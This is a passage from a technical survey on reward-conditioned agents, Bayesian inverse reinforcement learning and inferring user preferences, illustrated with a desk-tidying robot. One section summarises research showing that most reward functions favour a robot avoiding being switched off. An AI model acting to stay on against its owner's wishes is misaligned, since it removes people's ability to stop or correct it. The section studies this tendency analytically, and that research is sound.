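| Kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Overall | 57 | 24 | 18 |

The overall score weights the maze, the two bodies combined, and the kitchen equally, so the kitchen accounts for much of the gap. Without it, functional reward encoding averages 52 and forward-backward 35. Forward-backward also did clearly better on both velocity tasks. The methods differ in more than their encodings, since Frans and colleagues trained their own policy with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one used for the other two.

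The difference in the number of labels may matter more for an assistant. Functional reward encoding used 32 labelled states at test time, while the other two methods used 5,120. Frans and colleagues chose 5,120 to match earlier work, so those methods might work with fewer. If an owner took five seconds to rate each state, 32 ratings would take less than three minutes and 5,120 would take about seven hours.

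### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often call these systems behaviour foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines them as models that let an agent produce near-optimal policies for any given reward function with little or no extra computation. Current systems do not yet fully meet this definition, but the methods have moved from simulation to real robots.

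*BFM-Zero* (2025) ran a forward-backward policy on a Unitree G1, a real humanoid robot. The same network could follow a motion, reach a pose or maximise a reward. In *I-BFM*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to handling objects, with a single policy that carries, pushes and kicks boxes. It succeeded in 94.3% of carrying trials under normal conditions. After the robot had fallen over, it succeeded in 89.3%, compared with 1.3% for a planning-based method. The robot didn't need retraining for each job, but Han and colleagues still wrote a separate reward for each phase of a job, such as lifting, carrying and lowering. The system switches encodings as the job progresses.

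In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact forward-backward representation needs vectors with at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. A grid with 104 states and four actions needs 416 numbers, and no finite number is enough for a real room. With shorter vectors, the predicted values for some reward functions will be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. This rules out a guarantee for all preferences, but shorter vectors could still perform well on the usual ones, because the theorem doesn't establish whether people are likely to have the reward functions that cause these errors.

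Zheng and colleagues also find that the standard proof of convergence fails for this method because the method is circular. In a toy world with three states and three actions, training had not settled on a correct representation after 100,000 steps. Their simpler version predicts visits only for the policy that produced the data, then improves on that policy once. It converged in the toy world within 40,000 steps and beat ordinary forward-backward in eight of ten benchmark domains, though by only a few points in most of them. No method was best everywhere, and two rivals that learn something like distances between states did better on several mazes and object-handling tasks.

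Simpler ways of learning features have also performed well. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains features to predict the features of the next state. With this objective alone, the features tend to collapse, becoming too similar across states, and the agent does poorly on new rewards, so the method adds a term to prevent this.

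Another line of work keeps the trained policy and improves z. Most systems find z by least squares, which minimises the average squared error in the reward. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail when the important states are rare. If a cleared desk appears in 1% of the data, the fit depends mostly on the other 99%, and D's strongest wish may barely affect z. The paper's correction pushes the predicted rewards of good and bad states apart while staying close to the least-squares answer. It improved results for 18 of 20 tasks on one benchmark and 42 of 45 on another, but in one large maze the success rate of forward-backward fell from 51.5% to 45.7%.

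Tu and colleagues also prove a bound that helps explain why an encoding needn't reproduce a reward exactly:

reward lost ≤ (difference in visits) × (largest error in the reward)

If the wrong reward still leads the agent to the same states, the loss is zero.

All these tests assume that someone can supply rewards for a set of states in advance. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that this is impossible when the reward comes from direct user feedback, because the agent has to act before anyone can react. Their agent tries one z after another, preferring encodings that look rewarding so far or that would lead it to features it has seldom seen. They tested this on a 9 × 9 grid. In the study, the agent could end up clearing D's desk just to see what happens, which carries a penalty of 20.

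### When several preferences share an encoding

A short z can't distinguish every reward function, so some of them must share the same z. In Proposition 2, Ollivier derives the best policy for a shared z.

Fix a policy π and let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits it makes to state s. Its return under reward r is

V(π, r) = sum over s of d(s) × r(s)

The visits depend on the policy and the world but not on the reward. So when we average over all the reward functions that have encoding z, only r changes:

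E[V(π, r) | z] = sum over s of d(s) × E[r(s) | z] = V(π, mean reward given z)

For each z, training searches for the policy with the highest average return across the reward functions that share z. By this equation, that policy is also best for the mean of those reward functions.

If the encoder gives T and D the same z, the mean reward is −2 for tidying everything and 6.8 for sparing the desk, so the trained robot spares the desk. It does this because the mean is higher, not because it is cautious. If T had probability 0.9, the means would be 7 and 6.2, and the robot would clear every desk, even though one owner in ten would get 28 less reward than if it had spared theirs.

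So agents trained on this objective don't hedge. Ollivier calls the resulting policies "sharp", meaning that if the state with the highest mean reward is within reach, the agent goes straight there and stays. Uncertainty about the reward adds no randomness to its actions, even if the computation of z is noisy.

A different training objective can change this. Suppose training subtracts 0.02 times the variance of the return across owners. With T at 0.9, tidying everything earns 10 or −20, a variance of 81, so its score drops from 7 to 5.38. Sparing the desk earns 6 or 8, a variance of only 0.36, so its score barely drops, to about 6.19, and the robot leaves the desk alone. Ollivier analyses a penalty of this kind, but it isn't obvious how to build it into every training method.

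The proof also assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward after it receives z. This matters for an assistant because if T and D behave differently in front of the robot, the states it visits depend partly on who the owner is, and we can no longer hold d(s) fixed while averaging over r. A robot that could watch its owner for a minute might do better by starting with the bookshelf. For cases where the reward isn't fully known, Ollivier suggests meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to work out its current task as it acts.

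### What a mix-up costs

One way to compare the agents is to have each one serve every owner and record its regret, the reward lost by not following the best policy for that owner.

| | Owner is T | Owner is D |
|---|---|---|
| T's agent (tidies all) | 0 | 28 |
| D's agent (spares the desk) | 4 | 0 |

T's agent scores −20 for D, who could have had 8, so the regret is 28. D's agent scores 6 for T, who could have had 10, so the regret is 4. The first regret is seven times the second, although the agents differ in only one act. With the original prior, the average regret is 0.4 × 28 = 11.2 for T's agent and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for D's.

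Designers can't fill in such a table for a million candidates, but they could draw a hundred from the prior and compare all 10,000 pairs. With successor features, this takes little computation. Once the designers have the discounted totals for each agent, they can compute every entry with one weighted sum and a subtraction, without running any agent again.

The table is useful because the distance between two encodings is a poor guide to regret. An owner with weights (7, 1) wants the desk cleared, and one with weights (7, −1) wants it left alone. Their weights are close, and although their best policies are opposite, confusing them causes a regret of only 1 either way. D's weights are far from (7, −1), yet the same agent is perfect for both. Ingebrand and colleagues note that small changes in a reward can abruptly change the best policy, although most changes have a gradual effect. In a one-step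 choice like the robot's, the abrupt changes aren't very dangerous, because confusing two reward functions that never differ by more than ε on any outcome causes a regret of at most 2ε. The serious mix-ups are between preferences that differ greatly on something the agent is about to do.

### Agents that differ only in new situations

A regret table covers only the situations in which the designers measured regret. If every desk in the training rooms is empty, T's agent and D's agent leave each room in the same condition, so every entry in the table is zero, and the designers may conclude that the difference between T and D doesn't matter. But that difference produces a regret of 28 in the first study with papers on the desk.

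A reward-conditioned policy can also fail to use z, because training doesn't push the network to use it if the best action in the training rooms is the same for every z. The policy may then clear a full desk for both owners or for neither, depending on how the network generalises, even if z encodes each owner's preferences accurately. The designers can test for this by changing only z in the same room and checking whether the actions change where they should, but they first have to think of putting papers on the desk. Lavaland, the test world used for inverse reward design, has the same problem with lava that appears only after training.

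An agent can also reach states that its recorded data doesn't cover. Frans and colleagues found that their maze robot's value estimates had roughly the right shape for new rewards, but some runs failed when the robot got into states unlike those in its dataset. The robot hadn't learned how to move in those states, so a better encoding of the reward wouldn't have helped.

### Steps that many preferences favour

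Agents with different final aims may also start the same way. T's agent and D's agent both charge the battery and tidy the rest of the room, and their actions differ only after that.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves general results of this kind. In a range of Markov decision processes with suitable symmetries, most reward functions have a best policy that keeps the agent's options open, which often includes not being switched off. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or go into a hallway and settle in one of three rooms. The designers draw a reward for each of these four end states independently from the same distribution. The highest reward is in one of the rooms with probability 3/4, and the best policy is then to go into the hallway. With 99 rooms, the probability is 99%. None of these reward functions rewards survival itself.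 Turner extends the results beyond perfect optimisers to many other ways of making decisions, and shows that the proportion of reward functions that lead to this behaviour grows with the amount of power at stake.

What "most" means depends on how we count. The example treats all four end states alike, and Turner's theorems also compare each reward function with versions that shuffle the same rewards among the states. A realistic prior over human preferences isn't symmetrical, because nearly all owners want a robot to switch off when they tell it to. If candidates that strongly reward this have 95% of the probability, then 95% of agents drawn from the prior will switch off, however many other reward functions are possible.

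Random training rewards are much closer to Turner's setting. Under the white noise prior, staying on is best for exactly 3/4 of rewards if the four end states are equally common in the data. If the off state is very rare, its reward has a much larger variance and is usually far above or far below the others, so switching off is best about half the time. In both cases, a policy trained on such rewards is often trained to stay switched on. Whether it stays on for a real owner depends on z, so there is reason to check what the policy does when z is slightly wrong.

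An assistant that doesn't yet know its owner's preferences can benefit from keeping options open. For example, it can always clear papers off a desk later, but if it sorts a heap of them now, the owner may never get them back into their old order. Turner uses this idea in attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to carry out a range of other tasks. The method produced careful behaviour in small grid worlds even when those other tasks were random. A reward-conditioned agent already estimates values for many z, so designers could use those estimates to see how many preferences an action would make harder to satisfy, though they couldn't learn from the penalty which of those preferences matter.

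### Encodings unlike any in training

An owner will eventually want something the policy was not trained on. Di Ventura and colleagues separate two errors that can then occur. z may misdescribe the reward, or the policy may act badly even though z is right. They measured both errors in a 104-state grid, where the methods had about the same total error and differed mainly in how much of it came from each source.

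An error in z is fairly easy to detect if some labelled states are available. Suppose an owner cares about the order of the papers and no feature records it. The regression will still return some z, perhaps close to T's, and the robot will act on it. But the predicted rewards won't match the owner's labels for states where the order has changed. With functional reward encoding, designers can make the same check by holding back a few labels and comparing them with the decoder's predictions. Either check will reveal this error only if the labels include some states with disordered papers.

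An accurate reward encoding z doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The function encoder of Ingebrand and colleagues learns a set of basis functions and describes each reward function by its weights on them. They prove that if the encoder can represent two reward functions, it can also represent any weighted sum of them. This proof doesn't cover the policy, which is a separate network and may never have been trained on a reward like that sum.

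The most common unfamiliar encoding may be one that the robot makes itself by blending two known ones when it is unsure. If z is 0 for T and 1 for D, a robot that thinks T has probability 0.6 might feed its policy 0.4. The policy has never met 0.4 and could do anything, including clearing half the desk. When z is a list of feature weights, the blend does have a meaning:

0.6 × (6, 4) + 0.4 × (8, −28) = (6.8, −8.8)

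These are the weights of the mean reward, and they give 6.8 for sparing the desk and −2 for clearing it, as before. Blending forward-backward encodings also gives the correct result, because z is an average of rewards times fixed vectors. The encoder in functional reward encoding isn't linear, so it is safer to average the labels first and encode the result.

Even the linear methods can choose the wrong action if the encodings are rescaled. Bagot and colleagues note that rescaling every z to the same length before the policy receives it is standard practice. This doesn't affect the best policy for one owner, since doubling all the rewards leaves it unchanged, but it removes the information that D feels more strongly than T. Suppose the probability of T has risen to 0.7. The mean weight on a clear desk is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 28 = −5.6, so the robot should leave the desk alone. If the designers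 first rescale both encodings to length 1, the desk weights become 0.55 for T and −0.96 for D. The mean weight is then about +0.10, so the robot clears the desk.

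## Inferring the preference from behaviour at test time

A reward-conditioned policy needs a reward encoding z before it can serve an owner, and zero-shot methods usually compute z from sample states that someone has already labelled with rewards. Owners put books away, prefer one arrangement to another, or tell the robot to leave the desk alone, but they don't label states with rewards. The robot needs a human model to turn these actions, preferences and instructions into probabilities for T and D.

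*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) removes part of the labelling. The agent starts with a Gaussian prior over z, acts, sees the reward of each state it visits, and updates the Gaussian by linear regression. On simulated bodies, it needed only a handful of episodes to identify the task. But it still receives a numerical reward after every step, which a robot would not get from an owner who groans at a cleared desk.

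### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning fills the gap with the Boltzmann-rational human model. Written out in full, the posterior is

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ₜ [ exp(β Q(sₜ, aₜ; θ)) / Σₐ exp(β Q(sₜ, a; θ)) ]

Here ∏ multiplies over the steps the robot has observed, and Σ sums over every action the person could have taken at each step. Q(s, a; θ) is the value of action a in state s for a person with preference θ, including the later rewards the action leads to.

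The randomness of the world cancels out of the formula. A cup is as likely to slip from T's hand as from D's, so the probability of a slip multiplies both candidates equally and disappears when we rescale. This leaves a product over choices, which assumes that each choice is independent of the others once we know θ. The formula also describes someone who is simply doing a task. *Showing versus Doing* (2016) distinguishes this from demonstrating a task, where a person may choose actions in order to teach.

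### The skipped desk

Suppose the robot watches its owner tidy the study and skip the desk. With β = 1, the human model gives:

| | Owner is T | Owner is D |
|---|---|---|
| Value of skipping the desk | 1 | 2 |
| Value of tidying the desk | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of skipping | 0.269 | 0.881 |

For T, the probability is e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.269, and for D it is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.881. The values differ from the robot's rewards because they are for the owner's own actions. D knows which papers matter, so D can tidy the desk with less damage than the robot would. For T, the effort of tidying reduces the gain from it.

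Multiplying by the prior gives 0.6 × 0.269 = 0.161 for T and 0.4 × 0.881 = 0.352 for D. Rescaling these to sum to 1 raises the probability of D from 0.4 to 0.686. If the owner skips the desk again the next week, it rises to 0.877. If the owner had tidied the desk the first time, it would have dropped to 0.098. Tidying is stronger evidence than skipping because an owner with preference D loses more from the wrong choice than one with preference T, and so makes it less often.

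These inferences depend on β. With β = 0.1, one skip moves D only to 0.44, and with β = 5 it moves D to 0.99. Designers who don't know β can give it a prior as well. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis draw a reward function and a value of β together, then keep or reject the pair according to how well it explains the behaviour. In the study, suppose β is equally likely to be 1 or 0, where 0 means that the owner takes no account of the desk. Two skips then bring D to 0.68 instead of 0.877.

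The gap widens with more evidence. After ten skips, the odds in favour of D are about 95,000 to 1 with β fixed at 1 and about 190 to 1 with β uncertain. The first figure is hard to believe because an owner who hates filing may skip the desk for ten weeks for that one reason, and multiplying the likelihoods counts it ten times.

### Where the values come from

The example simply assumed the values 1, 2 and 0. In a real problem the robot has to compute them, and this is where most of the cost lies. The value of an action depends on what the person can do next:

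Q(s, a; θ) = r(s, a; θ) + γ × E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ)]

Each value on the left depends on the values for the next state, which depend on the values for the state after that. To compute the likelihood of a single action under one θ, the robot must therefore solve the whole planning problem for that θ. Ramachandran and Amir's original algorithm does this every time it tries a new reward function, which can be thousands of times.

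Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by running the equation backwards. If we propose the values first, the reward follows by subtraction:

r(s, a; θ) = Q(s, a; θ) − γ × E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ)]

ValueWalk samples possible sets of values, computes the likelihood of the person's actions from them, and derives the corresponding rewards to evaluate the prior. Experiments on small grids compared it with the original algorithm, PolicyWalk, by measuring the seconds each needed per effectively independent sample from the posterior.

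| Method | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.9 | 9 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with a faster sampler | 0.8 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Reward-conditioned agents offer another shortcut because their value functions, such as F(s, a, z)·z in the forward-backward method, already take z as an input. The robot could use these value functions in the human model and score an observed action under 1,000 candidates by running a network, without planning.

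Related methods can already infer an encoding from demonstrations quickly. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) lists a single demonstration among the ways to specify a task for a forward-backward agent. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) used four demonstrations per task to search for the encoding z whose policy best reproduces an expert's actions. The search took about a minute, while two methods that learn each task separately and guard against changes in the physics took 5 hours 23 minutes and 6 hours 10 minutes. However, the search returns only one z and no probabilities. The expert in these tests was also a pretrained model of the same kind, moving the same simulated body.

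The robot's values can be badly wrong for a person, who may not be able to do what the robot can. If an owner leaves the top shelf dusty because they can't reach it, a robot with a long arm, using its own values, would conclude that the owner likes dust. The robot makes the same error in the running example if it puts its own rewards into the human model (10 and 6 for T, −20 and 8 for D). The probability that T skips the desk then falls from 0.269 to 0.018, and a single skip raises the probability of D from 0.4 to 0.974 instead of 0.686. Rescaled encodings would add another error because they hide how strongly D feels.

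Agrawal and colleagues found that the standard search for z produced steadily worse behaviour when they made even modest changes to gravity, friction or the simulated body's weight. Choosing z for the worst case within a range of possible physics made the behaviour more robust, but took 5 to 10 minutes per task. They changed the body that had to act, not the one that gave the demonstrations, so their results don't measure the error from a human demonstrator. Their changes were also much smaller than the difference between a person and a robot.

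The natural remedy is to train a second conditioned value function for a simulated person, with a person's reach, speed and available actions. This would require only one extra round of training, whoever the owner is, but also a decent simulation of people tidying rooms.

### Approximating the posterior

With two candidates, the robot can compute the posterior exactly. With continuous weights it can't, and it has to approximate.

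*Sampling* methods such as ValueWalk produce a long list of reward functions, each appearing roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Given enough time, they are correct whatever the posterior's shape, which matters because that shape can be odd. In one of the small grids, the demonstrator always heads for a corner where the episode ends. The posterior allowed the corner to have a positive or slightly negative reward, since the demonstrator might like the corner or might just want the episode to end. But ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control tasks.

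*Variational* methods instead pick a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians, and find the member that fits best. AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, took 1 to 5 minutes on the same tasks. But it is overconfident, because it keeps only a single best estimate of the values, which makes its distribution over rewards much too narrow. QVIRL, which Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues introduced in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps a distribution over the values too. They tested it on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps each from a simulated Boltzmann-rational expert.

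| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Score of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 |

A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the best policy for the true reward. Even ValueWalk reached only 75, because 25 observed steps are too few to show how the expert values 64 squares. A robot deciding whether it knows enough to touch the desk can't rely on an interval that should contain the truth 90% of the time but contains it 52% of the time. QVIRL comes close to the sampler and scales much further. Learning from raw pixels and 20 demonstrations on two Atari games, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for a strong method that gives no posterior.

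A *particle filter* is a better fit for an assistant that sees its owner act all day. It holds a set of candidates from the prior, say 1,000, each with a weight. When the owner does something, the filter multiplies each weight by the probability of that action under that candidate. Once a few candidates hold most of the weight, it draws a new set in proportion to the weights and changes each one slightly, so that the set doesn't fill up with copies. The update uses only the latest action, whereas the sampler in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started from scratch each time new demonstrations came in. Combined with a conditioned value function, a particle filter looks like the way to run the whole scheme with the least compute. However, if there are 20 features, perhaps none of the 1,000 candidates is close to the owner's reward weights, and the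 filter will then settle on the least bad of them.

A *trained inference network* shifts computation to before deployment. The designers simulate people with preferences drawn from the prior, as in the forum proposals for training an assistant in simulation, and use them to train a network that outputs an approximate posterior in one pass. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a variant that outputs actions directly, using a transformer that adapts to a new task from a few preference judgements at deployment. Learned encoders for people who chat with a language model use a similar approach. Training such a network still requires a human model, but the model is now built into the simulated people, where a mistake is harder to spot.

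### Comparisons and corrections

Instead of watching, the robot can show the owner two recordings, A and B, and ask which is better. The usual human model for this is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred | θ) = exp(β R_A) / (exp(β R_A) + exp(β R_B))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two recordings under θ. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options, but it needs no planning because the robot only has to add up the rewards in each recording, so inference is very fast. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) first trained a network to compress Atari screens into a few features, then inferred weights on those features from preferences over demonstrations. They drew 100,000 samples from the posterior in five minutes on a laptop.

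Comparisons can also lead directly to a reward encoding. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) searched a trained forward-backward model for the encoding z that lines up with the preferred recordings and points away from the rejected ones. With the model frozen, this search has no local optima that are not global. They used 2,000 comparisons per task, and then tried retraining the model along with z. Scores run up to about 1,000.

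| Body | Best earlier method | Search for z only | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 338 | 69 | 571 |

The scheme is meant to serve a new owner without further training, and the results only partly support this. The search alone did well for the walker but failed for the point mass, a dot that has to reach a corner. Retraining helped a lot, but it took about an hour on the walker to outperform the best earlier method, and the robot would have to retrain for each owner.

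The number of comparisons is less of an obstacle than it looks. On the quadruped, cutting them from 2,000 to 200 lowered the retrained version's score by only about 10%. At ten seconds a comparison, that cuts the owner's time from five and a half hours to about half an hour. The method also stayed ahead of its rivals when 20% of the answers were flipped at random. However, most of these answers came from a script that knew the true reward. On three sets of real human judgements about robot hands and arms, Yang and colleagues' method beat its rivals clearly on one set and narrowly on another, and lost narrowly on the third.

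Corrections are comparisons that the owner starts. An owner who pushes the robot's arm away from the desk prefers the new motion to the one the robot was about to make, by enough to justify the effort of intervening. Suppose an owner with preference D would stop the robot 90% of the time, and an owner with preference T would stop it 5% of the time. A push then raises the probability of D from 0.4 to 0.92. If the owner is watching and doesn't intervene, the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.07. If the owner is away, the robot should not update, because it would be mistaking absence for approval.

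The same pattern applies to words, given a model of what T and D would each say, and to written reward functions, which inverse reward design uses as evidence.

### What the room already shows

The robot can learn something before its owner does anything at all. People have usually been acting in a room for years before a robot arrives, so the room already reflects what they want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this into a likelihood by adding up every past that could have led to the present:

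P(s₀ | θ) = sum over all pasts that end in s₀ of P(past | θ)

In their best-known test, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. The vase is intact, and someone who didn't care about vases would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that Alice does care and walks around it. The robot does walk over a carpet, because the room would look the same whether or not Alice minded the carpet being walked on.

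Changing as little as possible would be a simpler rule, but the owner may not want everything to stay as it is. Shah and colleagues tested robots in a room with a toy train running along a track. A robot penalized for any deviation from the initial state broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. Their robot left the train alone. In another room, their robot found two apples in a basket and started picking apples without instructions.

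The method can't detect a preference that Alice had no occasion to act on. When the vase stood far from any route she would have taken, it would have survived whether or not she cared about it, and the robot broke it. The method also needs to know roughly how long Alice has been in the room. In one test, a toy train was running on a fresh battery. If the robot assumed that Alice had been there for 100 steps, the only explanation was that she had waited until the 98th to put the battery in. No sensible preference would explain that wait, and the robot's performance dropped.

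All these rooms were small grids with known physics and hand-written features. Shah and colleagues also settled for the single most likely θ, because a version that sampled from the posterior was noisy and slow. This is a real loss for an assistant, because a desk covered in paper may belong to D, or to T after a bad month, and the robot should keep both possibilities in mind. It could infer more from neat stacks than from a mess, since someone had to make the stacks.

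### Choosing what to ask

Owners will put up with only so many questions, so it matters which ones the robot asks. A common rule is to pick the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. With probabilities of 0.6 for T and 0.4 for D, it is 0.97 bits. Suppose the robot asks whether to skip the desk, and the owner's answers are as reliable as their tidying was. The owner would then say "skip it" with probability 0.269 under T and 0.881 under D. "Skip it" would raise the probability of D to 0.686, and "tidy it" would lower it to 0.098. The average remaining entropy over the two answers is 0.69 bits, so the question is expected to reduce entropy by 0.28 bits. Asking whether to tidy the bookshelf would not reduce it, because the owner would give the same answer under T and D.

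An older rule scores a question by how much of the prior each answer would eliminate. ICML's *Learning Objectives and Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, presents it geometrically. If rewards are weighted sums of features, a comparison between A and B cuts the space of weights along a plane, and the answer shows which side the owner's weights are on. The robot picks the pair whose less informative answer removes the most probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this rule can favour a useless question. If A and B are identical, the owner picks each half the time, so either answer halves the probability of every candidate reward function. The question scores well because half the total is removed, even though the robot learns nothing. Information gain correctly scores it at zero.

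Robots also have to build their own questions, and both recordings in a question must show things that could physically happen. The effort seems worthwhile. In an example in the ICML slides, a robot learned to put items on a shelf after ten questions chosen to be informative, but after ten random questions it still hadn't properly learned not to drop things.

To choose informative queries, a robot needs a posterior with reliable uncertainty estimates. In the grid tests of Bajgar and colleagues, the robot could request up to 30 short demonstrations and choose where each one started. QVIRL nearly matched the exact sampler, but AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests because its uncertainty estimates no longer helped identify useful queries. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports that a variational method's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable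 for choosing queries.

Suppose T and D share the study and either may answer the robot's questions. The slides cite a proof that pairwise comparisons can't distinguish a mixture of two preferences from a single one, however many the robot collects. Rankings of several options can, because each ranking comes from one person's preferences. The robot could ask whoever replies to rank four photographs of the study, though it would be simpler to find out who is answering.

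## Inferring a user's preferences in language models

A chat assistant faces the same problem as the tidying robot, on a much larger scale. Some users want a full explanation and others want one line, and most of them never say so. The same scheme applies fairly directly. The prior comes from earlier users, each of whom has compared some pairs of replies. A reward model, here a network that scores replies, takes a user variable z as an extra input, and the language model can take z too. The system then estimates z for a new user from their first few choices.

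In an early example, *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), an agent books flights at a user's request and treats each request as evidence about θ, a list of the weights the user gives to features such as carrier and price. It can then choose from new lists of flights without further instructions. With so few features, the agent can use the same Bayesian calculation as in the study. Nobody has a comparable list of features for open conversation, so later methods learn from data what z should represent.

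### Counting heads

Developers train most chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices with the Bradley–Terry model, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The usual reward model has no variable for the user, so it treats everybody's choices as if one person had made them.

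Suppose people who each own a study ask a chat assistant for a plan to tidy it, and compare two answers, one that clears everything and one that spares the desk. With the original rewards and β = 1, T picks the full plan with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98, and D almost never picks it. If 60% of owners are like T and the rest are like D, the full plan wins 59% of the comparisons. A single reward model fits this best by scoring the full plan higher by ln(0.589/0.411) = 0.36, and the language model then recommends the full plan to everyone. But the average reward across owners is −2 for the full plan and 6.8 for the plan that spares the desk. The reward model favors the plan that most owners prefer, although D has seven times as much at stake as T. More data won't help, because it only makes the estimate of the 59% more precise.

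A shared reward model gives two replies nearly equal scores when the groups of users who prefer each one are the same size. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. The shared model scores both replies about the same and satisfies neither user.

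### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, added the missing user variable. Their z is a short vector that nobody observes, and training works like this:

1. Take a handful of comparisons by one user. A frozen language model turns each reply, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers. An encoder network combines these lists with the user's choices and outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of z. This Gaussian, q(z | comparisons), is the approximate posterior.
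2. Draw a z from it.
3. Score two replies, A and B, with the conditioned reward model r(reply, z), and use the Bradley–Terry model to predict which one the same user chose.
4. Adjust both networks to increase

E[log P(the user's choice | z)] − KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when z helps to predict what the user chose. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's Gaussian is from the prior p(z), and is zero when they match. It keeps the encoder's estimate of a user from being more precise than the predictions justify. Together the two terms give a lower bound on the log probability of the user's choice averaged over every possible z, which would take too much computation to calculate directly.

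The prior p(z) is a standard Gaussian and contains no information about people. The reward model captures the population by learning what users in each region of the latent space tend to like. If 60% of the training users resemble T, about 60% of the Gaussian's probability mass should come to represent users like T.

Poddar and colleagues then train a reward-conditioned policy on values of z drawn from the prior. When a new user answers a few comparisons, the encoder turns the answers into a z, which the policy can use without retraining.

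One difficulty is that comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards. Scores of 100 and 50 predict the same choices as scores of 50 and 0, because only the difference matters. Even the difference is hard to pin down, since a gap of 1,000 fits a user who always picks A about as well as a gap of 10. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on vastly different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for everybody. Their remedy was to replace each reward with a probability:

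r′(A, z) = average over other options B of P(A preferred to B | z)

This always lies between 0 and 1. It works well once the assistant knows its user's preferences, but like any fixed range, it doesn't show how much is at stake. An assistant that was still unsure about its user would therefore be back to counting how many of the possible preferences favor each option.

Poddar and colleagues tested variational preference learning on language with invented users. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored replies for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One invented user always chose the more helpful reply and the other the more honest one, and the researchers removed the pairs on which the two agreed. A single reward model predicted 50% of choices correctly, as it must when the users always disagree, and variational preference learning predicted 75%. With four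 users, the figures were 53% and 61%. Variational preference learning still did better than the single model when a quarter of a user's answers were flipped at random. When half were flipped, it did no better, as expected, because such answers contain no information.

### When the vector is empty

The method failed a retest in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which used newer language models and four invented users. It predicted 57.0% of choices, compared with 57.1% for a single reward model. The encoder was giving every user practically the same z. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known in other models with hidden variables. Kim and Kim suggest that z is unreliable early in training, because preferences about text are noisy and hard to compress, and that the reward model learns to ignore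 it and use only the replies. After that, moving the encoder's output away from the prior brings no benefit.

Kim and Kim diagnosed the collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected reply in every comparison, which describes a user with the opposite tastes. The swap hardly changed z in a collapsed model, but in a working model it reversed the sign of z's mean and left the variance the same. They then trained the encoder to respond to swaps as the working model did and made some other changes, and accuracy with four users rose to 61.6%.

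With two users, the improvement was only about one point, from 62.3% for the single model to 63.3%. Variational preference learning scored 62.4% there, even though 88% of the entries in its z did vary from user to user. So a vector can differ between users without helping to predict what they choose. (These figures aren't comparable with those from 2024. The single model scored 50% on two users then and 62% here, probably because Kim and Kim kept more pairs on which the users agree.)

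### How many examples, and which ones

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*. Their encoder averages over the user's comparisons, so it accepts any number of them, and it outputs a single z rather than a distribution. One version has no separate reward model. Instead, a second network turns the user's comparisons into multipliers for the language model's weights, so the model's behaviour changes with each user.

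In the simplest test, two groups of equal size choose between numbers from 0 to 1. Both groups prefer higher numbers up to 0.5. Above 0.5, one group still prefers higher numbers and the other prefers lower ones.

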